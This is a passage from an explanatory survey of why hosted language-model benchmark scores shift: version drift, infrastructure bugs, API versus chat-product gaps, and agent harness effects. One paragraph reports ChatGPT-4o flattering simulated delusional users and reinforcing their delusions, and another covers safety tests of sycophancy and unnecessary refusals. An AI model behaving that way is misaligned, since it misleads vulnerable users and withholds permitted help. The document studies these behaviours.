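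In the replies that Chen and colleagues print, the March version of GPT-4 correctly classified 16,450 and 9,175 but did not identify 3 as a factor of 4,323. These replies are consistent with GPT-4 relying on the last digit, but they do not prove that it did.

### Behaviour and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Fine-tuning can bring out or suppress a capability, so behaviour can change sharply while capability stays much the same.

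On the prime-number test, GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. The June version was ignoring the instruction to think step by step and simply answering "[No]". Chen and colleagues also ran the test without that instruction. They did the same with a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short range. (A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, again and again, eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, which gives 1.) These are GPT-4's scores, in per cent:

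| Task and prompt | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes and composites, no instruction | 59.6 | 51.0 |
| Primes and composites, "think step by step" | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Happy numbers, no instruction | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Happy numbers, "think step by step" | 83.6 | 35.2 |

Without the instruction, the two versions are fairly close, and the June version is slightly ahead on happy numbers. So most of the drop comes from the June version's failure to write out its steps when asked. It might have written them out with a different prompt. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that the study gave no evidence of lost capability and that the newer version needed slightly different prompts. To show a loss of capability, a tester would have to look for the best prompt for each version and still find a gap.

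The coding test showed a similar change. Chen and colleagues gave 50 easy programming problems to GPT-4, asked for code only, and submitted each reply unedited to an automatic judge. The share that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After the researchers removed the extra text, 52% of the March replies and 70% of the June replies passed. The June version may have been better at programming, but software that ran its replies unedited would have failed on 90% of the problems.

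Chance can also make two versions look different. About 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between March and June. Chen and colleagues ran each version twice to see how much of this was random, and found that 2.8% of answers changed between the two March runs and 7.0% between the two June runs.

### Dated snapshots and floating names

OpenAI offered the March and June versions as snapshots, fixed versions that a customer can request by date. A floating name such as "gpt-4o" points to whichever version OpenAI currently assigns to it. Michaelov and colleagues count three dated versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, and note that the default could change with each release. Someone who tested the floating name in July and again in December may have tested different weights.

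A dated model name is meant to refer to fixed weights, but the company can still change the rest of the system, including its safeguards, routing, hosting software and numerical precision. The date in GPT-5's hidden system prompt also changes every day.

Snapshots also expire. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept them available for only a few months in 2023. The GPT-3.5 versions in the study are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those tests. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that lets users choose an exact version, keeps old versions available and assures users that it does both. They advise researchers to report the version and date of each test. With that information, later readers can at least tell when a model may behave differently.

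### Worse replies without a new model

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's replies had become worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three infrastructure faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of them.
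- A configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some replies from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* mentions odd characters and broken code.
- A compiler bug interfered with the step that finds the most likely next tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic dates the first fault to 5 August and its fix to 4 September. The faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different hardware, which made them hard to diagnose. Anthropic also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

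A benchmark could easily miss a fault of this size. Suppose the wrong server lowers the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. If 16% of requests go to that server, the expected score falls by 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points, about one standard error on GPQA Diamond.

The software around a model can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in spring 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, then reversed this on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. From 16 to 20 April, the system prompt limited the length of replies, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore ran in at least five configurations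 within seven weeks. The API was unaffected, so testing the model through it would not have revealed any of these problems.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

One name can also refer to different weights at the same time. In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of replies. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison at first thought the released model had earned that ranking, then noticed that Meta had credited the score to "an experimental chat version" in its announcement.

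LMArena published more than 2,000 of the paired comparisons and added the released model to the leaderboard. It said that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The customized version wrote longer replies with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as later saying that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version to rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning and ranked lower.

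*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the leaderboard before the Llama 4 release. Picking the best of many variants can raise a score by chance alone. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above their true level.

### Tracking token probabilities

Running a full benchmark every hour would reveal many changes, but it would be expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) propose a much cheaper method for endpoints that return token probabilities. They send the letter "x", request one token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so they compare averages over repeated requests.

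Suppose the average values for three tokens are −0.70, −1.60 and −2.30 on one day, and −1.40, −0.90 and −4.10 on the next. The absolute differences are 0.70, 0.70 and 1.80, which average 1.07. Shuffling the replies between the two days, as in the character-matching test, shows whether chance could explain a difference this large.

The researchers tested the method on slightly altered copies of five open models. The middle column shows how often a changed model gave a larger difference than an unchanged one; guessing would give 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

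| Method | Detection | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Character matching | 0.670 | $146 |

They then checked 189 endpoints from 10 companies every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the weights are published.

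OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered no alarms. At the overall rate, there would have been about six, so those endpoints were probably more stable than average, though the strict threshold would miss small changes. GPT-4o did trigger an alarm on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

An alarm does not show what changed. At one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same but the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a minor change to the software that converts tokens to text. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier alarms, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

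### Repeating inputs on which a model is nearly undecided

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned token probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", prompts for which two candidates for the first output token are almost equally likely.

When two tokens are equally likely, a tiny change in the weights can decide which one appears at low temperatures. Suppose the change raises the logarithm of one token's probability by 0.05 relative to the other's. At temperature 1, the split moves from 50–50 to about 51–49, which would take thousands of replies to detect. At temperature 0.01, the difference is divided by 0.01 and becomes 5, so the favoured token appears in more than 99% of replies. If one token was already far ahead, the same change would have no visible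 effect.

To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that produce different first tokens. They sample each selected prompt 50 times as a reference. Each later check needs only three replies to each of five prompts. If two tokens are still exactly tied on every prompt, a prompt gives the same token three times with probability 1/4, and all five do so with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. So if every prompt gives the same token three times, something has probably changed.

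The team monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One had a public explanation. Together AI had listed in its changelog that it was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights. Customers who did not read the changelog could have kept using the old name without noticing the switch.

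Checking each of these endpoints hourly would cost about $0.52 a year. But the method needs a low temperature and a visible first token, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra offer neither.

Both methods record only the first token of replies to meaningless prompts, so an auditor needs other tests to find out how an endpoint's answers have changed. For open weights, the auditor can, for example, compare the endpoint with a reference deployment. For closed models, the auditor needs a record of earlier replies. The DailyBench project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, recommends asking models about a wide range of topics every day or week and storing the replies. Without such a record, researchers cannot later study how a model's answers affected an election.

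## The same model through an API and through a chat product: ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Most people who use a hosted model do so only through a chat product, where the company adds its own instructions, chooses the settings and may draw on the user's earlier conversations. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested context validity, meaning whether a measurement made in one setting holds in another. They sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to the matching APIs at the same time. On average, the APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher.

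### How the audit matched the two routes

The Stanford team tested seven chat systems: GPT 5.3 Instant, GPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. It matched each one to the closest API model it could identify from company documentation and the names shown in the product. Between 6 March and 24 May 2026, it sent each of 1,458 prompts five times to every chat system and five times to the matching API model, which produced about 102,000 replies.

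Six of the nine benchmarks are older tests: ARC (school science), GSM8K, MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense). Together they contain 28,659 questions, so the team used a published selection of the 858 most informative. They added 200 questions from BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, 200 expert-level factual questions from AA-Omniscience, and 100 pairs of posts from AITA. In each AITA post, a user describes a conflict and asks who was in the wrong. The second post in each pair reverses the perspective so that the user is at fault, and a model fails the pair if it sides with the user both times.

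For each company, the team opened new accounts with the same plan (ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Pro or Google AI Pro) and the same settings. They rotated the five runs among these accounts and started each run with an empty browser profile. The paper's main text describes a new conversation for every question, but according to an appendix, the BBQ questions shared one session. This probably made little difference, because when the team repeated BBQ with separate conversations, Claude Haiku scored 83.1% instead of 84.0%, and GPT 5.3 Instant 93.7% instead of 93.9%.

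They turned off memory and chat history in all three products, and turned off tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini offers no way to turn off web search, so they began every Gemini prompt, in both the API and the chat product, with a request not to use it. This is a weaker control because the model may not follow the request.

To rule out changes over time, the software waited until every browser and API session had its prompt ready, then submitted them all within seconds. It later reduced the web pages to plain text and graded both sets of replies the same way, mostly with GPT-4o mini. A manual check of 1,280 replies, nearly all of which the software had marked wrong or unreadable, matched the answer the software had recorded in 98.7% of cases. The score leaves out refusals and unreadable replies, but these 71 replies are too few to explain the gap.

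### Where the gaps were

All seven systems scored higher through the API. The last column shows how much more consistent the API's results were from run to run.

| System | API score (%) | Chat score (%) | Gap (points) | Gap in consistency (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 85.7 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 88.9 | 84.3 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.8 | 76.1 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
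| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.7 | 84.1 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.7 | 87.3 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 90.4 | 86.1 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 90.6 | 88.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The gaps varied much more between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | API score (%) | Chat score (%) | Range of gaps across systems (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 99.0 | 98.6 | −0.3 to 1.2 | 0.32 |
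| GSM8K | 98.7 | 97.0 | 0.1 to 5.0 | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | 94.4 | 93.5 | −3.1 to 3.3 | 0.75 |
| MMLU | 94.7 | 93.2 | −0.4 to 4.0 | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 89.1 | 0.0 to 8.7 | 0.96 |
| WinoGrande | 93.8 | 88.5 | −1.7 to 19.0 | 0.50 |
| BBQ | 93.3 | 91.1 | −2.5 to 4.6 | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | 49.9 | 46.0 | 1.7 to 9.8 | 0.96 |
| AITA | 79.1 | 67.2 | −3.0 to 28.4 | 0.50 |

Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, the API scored higher in 52, the same in four and lower in seven. The average gap is 3.4 points, but it falls to about 2.3 without AITA, on which Claude Haiku passed 72.6% of the pairs through the API and only 44.2% in the chat product.

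The 95% interval for the 3.4-point gap runs from 1.2 to 5.6 points. It is wide because the calculation treats the nine benchmarks as a sample of all possible benchmarks. When the team kept these nine and resampled only the questions, they got a gap of 3.2 points and an interval from 2.8 to 3.6. The gap on these nine benchmarks is well established, but its size on another benchmark is hard to predict.

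Consistency here means test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong. If a system answers a question correctly in four runs out of five, six of the ten pairs of runs agree, so agreement is 60%. Average agreement was 96.9% for the APIs and 94.8% for the chat products. GPT 5.4 Thinking had the largest drop, from 95.9% to 77.5% on WinoGrande. Its score on that test also fell, from 94.0% to 75.0%.

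### Changes in ranking

The rank correlation in the table compares the order of the seven systems on the two routes. It is 1 if the order is the same and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is a system's change in rank and n is the number of systems. On TruthfulQA, only Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet change places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/336, or 0.96.

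The average correlation between API and chat results over the nine benchmarks was 0.52, but the low values come mostly from tests on which the systems score almost the same. On GSM8K, all seven API scores lie between 97.9% and 99.1%, a range of about three questions. The order of systems this close together could also change between repeated API runs, and the paper gives no correlation between such runs for comparison. When the scores for all nine benchmarks are pooled, the only change in ranking is that Claude Opus overtakes Gemini 3 Flash Fast in the chat products.

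Some pairs of models from the same company swapped rank between the API and the chat product. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking led GPT 5.3 Instant by 1.3 points through the API but trailed it by 3.1 points in ChatGPT. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet led Claude Haiku by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 points in the chat product. A 0.7-point deficit is only about one question, but losing a 5-point lead would matter to someone choosing between the two models.

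### Is the gap as large as a change of model version?

Wang, Baumann and colleagues write that switching from the API to the chat product can lower performance as much as going back a full model version. For the version comparison, they tested GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with reasoning turned off through the API, and the scores differed by 4.5 points on average. The gap between API and chat for GPT 5.4 Thinking averaged 5.0 points, with each benchmark weighted equally.

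The 4.5-point figure doesn't account for the direction of each difference. GPT 5.4 without reasoning scored lower than GPT 5.3 on eight of the nine benchmarks but much higher on AITA, and going back to GPT 5.3 would have raised the average score by 1.3 points. Without WinoGrande, the 5.0-point gap would be 3.3 points. The comparison supports the narrower claim that the choice of route can change a benchmark score by about as much as the choice between these two versions.

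### Trying to reproduce the chat product through the API

Researchers could keep using the API as a substitute for the chat product if they could set it up to behave the same way. The most obvious difference is the hidden system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps start every conversation with one, and updates to that prompt do not apply to the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes only the version used in some chats with web search turned off.

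The Stanford team found publicly circulating system prompts for five of the seven systems and added them to the API requests. These texts may have been incomplete or out of date. The results, in per cent, varied widely:

| System and benchmark | API | API with system prompt | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, WinoGrande | 97.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, AITA | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
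| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0 | 92.6 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, AITA | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AITA | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |

The prompt reproduced the chat score almost exactly in the first case, had little effect in the third, and moved Claude Opus in the wrong direction in the last. API scores still differed significantly from the chat product's in 22 of the 45 combinations of system and benchmark. The paper reports that the average mismatch fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points, but its individual results average 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them. By either calculation, the prompts did not make the API a reliable substitute for the chat product.

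The system prompts did lower the API's scores overall. If positive and negative gaps are allowed to cancel out, the average gap in those 45 results shrinks from 3.4 to 0.5 points. Part of that reduction comes from one outlier, GPT 5.3 Instant on HellaSwag, whose API score fell from 88.3% to 63.0% with the prompt although ChatGPT scored 91.3%. Without it, the gap still shrinks from 3.6 to 1.1 points. A researcher who looked only at the average might conclude that the system prompt explained nearly all of the gap, even though it often changed the wrong scores.

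The prompts came closer to reproducing the chat products' lower consistency. They reduced the API's test-retest agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was not significantly different from the chat products' 94.8%.

The team also varied temperature, top-p and the amount of reasoning for four models on BBQ and HellaSwag. None of the eight sampling tests changed accuracy significantly. Only one of the eight reasoning tests did, with GPT 5.4 rising on HellaSwag from 92.1% at low effort to 94.4% at high effort. These tests left out WinoGrande and AITA, where the gaps were largest. A lack of reasoning probably doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's 75.0% on WinoGrande, because GPT 5.4 scored 85.4% through the API with reasoning turned off.

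### What could still differ between the routes

The main limitation is that nobody outside the companies could confirm that the API and the chat product used the same weights. A company could use one public name for two different checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights). Routing, safeguards, default settings and hosting software could also differ. The paper lists a thinking level for each Gemini match but no reasoning level for GPT 5.4, so ChatGPT may have used a different amount of reasoning from the API.

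The team compared three accounts at each company on BBQ to look for signs that accounts were routed differently. Scores differed by at most about 1 point for Claude and Gemini. For ChatGPT they ranged from 90.7% to 93.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This makes large differences between accounts unlikely, but every account was on a paid plan, and a company may treat free users differently.

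The test questions were also unlike normal chat. Many prompts consisted of several solved exam questions followed by a new one and the word "Answer:". The gap could be larger or smaller for the longer, more conversational requests people usually make.

### Memory and long conversations

Turning off memory made the comparison more controlled but less like everyday use. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, instead recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the same prompts to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the API. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API replies but only 35% of replies to real users.

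Personalization may not explain the whole difference, since the chat products also add hidden instructions to users' prompts. To study personalization separately, Wang, Ho and Koyejo added other people's chat histories or user profiles to API requests. On 514 MMLU questions, scores varied more across ten of these simulated users than across ten plain API runs. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with an added history that it had not given in the plain runs.

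In long conversations, the gap between the API and the chat product can reverse. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, using another model to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. For the API tests, they used models that OpenAI provides for evaluating the behaviour of its chat models. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat product. ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat more in the chat product. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each model and route, but testing either model only through the API would have given a misleading picture of the chat product.

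### Using API scores to describe what the public receives

An API score is the right measure for a developer who will build on that API with the same settings, but it is indirect evidence of how ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini performs as a chat product. Subtracting 3.4 points from the API score would not correct for the difference, because the gap varies by system and task, and the chat product sometimes scores higher.

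Election questions have repeatedly led to disputes over whether API tests reflect what chatbot users see. In January 2024, researchers and election officials tested five models through their APIs and rated more than half of the replies inaccurate. *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* (Burke, 2024) quotes a Meta spokesman who called the findings "meaningless" because they did not match what people normally experience with a chatbot. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a small follow-up on the public chatbots weeks later. Meta AI referred voters to a government website, and Gemini suggested a Google search. Claude and ChatGPT correctly explained that Texas bans campaign clothing near polling places, though they had got this wrong through their APIs. Some of the improvement could have come from updates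 between the two tests.

The companies' objection was therefore reasonable in 2024, but it does not always hold. Before the 2026 US midterms, a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used the API, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes an NPR investigation. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

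Testing the product directly settles such disputes but takes much longer. The Stanford team limited itself to 150 queries every three hours, so the 7,290 prompts for one system would take about six days. Companies' terms of service may also restrict automated use of their websites. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), a Canadian study, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both the API and the consumer product, and used the difference to measure how much protection the product adds. It could test Meta AI only as a product because Meta AI had no public API at the time.

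## The same model with different agent software and web search

A developer who builds an agent on an API replaces the chat product's software with a harness, which controls what the model reads, which tools it can use and when it stops. The same model can score very differently in two different harnesses. If the agent can search the web, its score also depends on what is online on the day of the test.

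### What a harness decides at each turn

An agent works in a loop: the harness sends the model a text, carries out the action in its reply and adds the result to the next text. The network keeps no memory between turns, so all it knows about its earlier work is what the harness sends back. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, list the decisions involved:

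- **Context:** which instructions, files and earlier results go into the next text.
- **Tools:** whether the model gets only a command line or also, for example, a code search and an editor.
- **Parsing:** how the software recognises a tool call in the model's reply.
- **Retries:** what happens after a failed command or a malformed call.
- **Summaries:** what the software drops or condenses when the history becomes too long.
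- **Stopping:** how many steps the model gets, and whether anything checks the work before the harness accepts it.

Small differences in agent software can determine whether a model passes a task. τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service requests, comes with four harnesses. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) point out that one harness ends the task if the model writes a malformed tool call, while another lets the model continue. The format of the API requests can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own API format and the standard one that many harnesses use.

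### One coding task in two harnesses

Here is an invented example. In a shop's accounting software, the function `date_range` leaves out the last day of every period. This makes monthly and quarterly totals too low. Weekly totals are correct because their code adds the missing day itself. A bug report mentions only the monthly totals, but the benchmark's hidden tests check all three. The same model attempts the repair in two harnesses:

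| Stage | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| The model searches for `date_range` | Shows the first 200 lines of results, mostly old log files, and cuts off the rest | Lists the code files that contain the name, including the one that defines it |
| The model makes a fix | It never sees the faulty function, so it adds a day to the monthly total | It corrects `date_range` |
| The model says it has finished | Accepts the work | Runs the project's own tests and reports that weekly totals now include an extra day |
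| The model continues | No further turn | It removes the extra day from the weekly total |
| Hidden tests | Quarterly totals fail | All pass |

The benchmark records a failure in harness A and a success in harness B. The model in A made a reasonable repair given the information it had. Harness B requires more turns, though, and a three-turn limit would have stopped the model before it corrected the weekly totals.

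### How far the scores move

Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, Scale AI's standard harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point range among six leading models in SEAL, which score from 41.0% to 45.9%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took these figures from a leaderboard run by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The two Opus runs were not a controlled experiment and may also have differed in reasoning effort or step limits.

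Epoch AI found that switching the agent software, or harness, changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the harness the largest single influence on results on this benchmark, especially for weaker models.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several harnesses, shows even larger gaps between harnesses. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in SWE-agent, which is designed for software repair, and 34% in a general-purpose harness. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively. The specialised harness's higher scores are unsurprising, but someone who knew only the model's name could not tell which score to expect.

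To control more of the differences, Zhang, Xu and colleagues built three harnesses and ran three models in each on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one condensed the context, simplified the tools and retried failed calls. The full one also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Every combination had two runs and a limit of 50 steps. The scores are percentages:

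| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

A different model scores highest in each harness. The variance between harnesses is 7.8 times the variance between models, but this ratio partly reflects the study's design. The three models had similar scores on a coding leaderboard, while the harnesses ranged from bare to elaborate. Three models of very different strength would have produced a much lower ratio. Some of the changes in ranking may also be due to chance. Each score comes from 200 attempts, so the half-point gap between GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 in the minimal harness is a single attempt. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full harness are much harder to explain by chance, since all three models show them.

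### Two tests on assistant and customer-service tasks

GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered predictions before running five models in three harnesses. The first, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and action in a single loop. The second uses the same model as planner, actor and rater. The third has the model write a full plan before carrying it out.

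Starace predicted that the best and worst harness would differ by at least 10 points for at least one model on the easier questions (Level 1). Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 23 points. On the 86 harder questions (Level 2), the gaps were as follows:

| Model | Gap, all runs (points) | Gap without runs affected by a software fault (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
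| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The fault interrupted runs of the Claude models, mostly in the two planning harnesses, and the first column counts those runs as wrong. Starace had also predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but at Level 2 the strongest Claude model gained the most from planning.

All three harnesses were meant to have the same tools, but ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The 28-point gap therefore cannot be attributed to the loop alone. Opus did worst in ReAct at Level 2, so the tools could explain some of its deficit. Starace also left reasoning off for all models to save money, and completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs. Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of three scores, so GPT-5.5's 6-point gap is weak evidence of a real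 effect.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on τ-bench, with one attempt at each of 15 tasks. The table gives the number of tasks solved:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o's reward, the share of tasks solved, is 0.267 lower with ReAct than with the tool-calling harness, a difference of only four tasks. When the researchers reran Sonnet in the tool-calling harness with the same setup, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11, a change half as large as the largest harness effect in the table. None of the differences within a model is statistically significant. The best evidence for a real effect is that ReAct came last for all three models.

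### When a new harness changes the ranking

A harness that adds ten points to every model's score does not change the ranking. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied how often rankings stay the same in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, using more than 30,000 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. They measure reliability as the variance from lasting differences between the things being ranked, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance from anything else that can change their order. Reliability is 1 if the ranking would always come out the same and close to 0 if the ranking is mostly noise.

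Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 across benchmarks for fixed combinations of model and harness, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models themselves. A leaderboard can therefore rank complete agents reliably without reliably showing which model is better.

The researchers also measured how similar the model rankings were under two harnesses on the same tasks. Agreement ranged from 0.151 to 0.852, so the choice of harness largely determines the ranking on some benchmarks but hardly affects it on others.

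Adding tasks does little to make a model ranking more reliable. Suppose lasting differences between models have a variance of 4, and the advantage that a harness gives to particular models also has a variance of 4. With one harness and unlimited tasks, reliability cannot exceed 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5. Averaging over four harnesses reduces the second variance to 1 and raises the limit to 0.8. In the real data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. But most of the benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard have only two harnesses, so the estimates of how harnesses differ are based on few examples.

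Starace, however, cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga with 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the harness made scores harder to predict but rankings stayed stable. Studies may disagree partly because some test models with a wider range of ability than others. A weak harness is unlikely to put the best model tested below the worst, but it can easily reorder three models that are two points apart.

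### A small average effect with large exceptions

The strongest evidence against a large general effect of the harness comes from safety tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and in three harnesses, producing 60,112 graded replies in total. The type of harness explained 0.5% of the variance in the results, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

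ReAct and a multi-agent harness each lowered the share of safe replies by 0.8 points on average, within the 2-point margin that Gringras set in advance for treating two conditions as equivalent. A "map-reduce" harness, which splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered the share by 7.3 points.

A harness can lower the share of safe replies by 7.3 points even though the choice of harness explains only about 0.5% of the variance in results. This is possible because each reply is either safe or unsafe, and most of the variation comes from differences between individual questions and replies. The average effects of the four conditions are 0, −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 points, which have a variance of about 8.7 squared points. If three-quarters of all replies are safe, the variance of a single result is 75 × 25 = 1,875 squared points, and 8.7 is about 0.5% of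 that.

Averaging across models can also hide opposite effects. On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, an average gain of 1 point. When a harness affects models differently, it is difficult to attribute a score gap to the model.

The map-reduce harness changed the questions too. Many were multiple choice, and splitting them up usually removed the answer options before the copies of the model saw them. In a separate test, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. The two versions also had different graders, so those changes reflect both the question format and the grading.

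These results are compatible with those from SWE-bench. A safety question usually needs only one reply, so the harness has few chances to affect the result, while a software repair can take dozens of turns. Zhang, Xu and colleagues make their claim about the importance of harnesses only for such long tasks and for models of similar strength.

### When the harness does the work

A harness can do so much of a task that the model has little effect on the score. In ComtradeBench, an agent downloads trade records page by page, retries after errors, removes duplicates and submits the result. The original harness did all of this itself. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

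Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, who include the benchmark's developers, then compared seven models on one of its tasks. In the original harness, all seven submitted identical data. When the models had to make the decisions and write out the records themselves, four still had perfect scores, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero.

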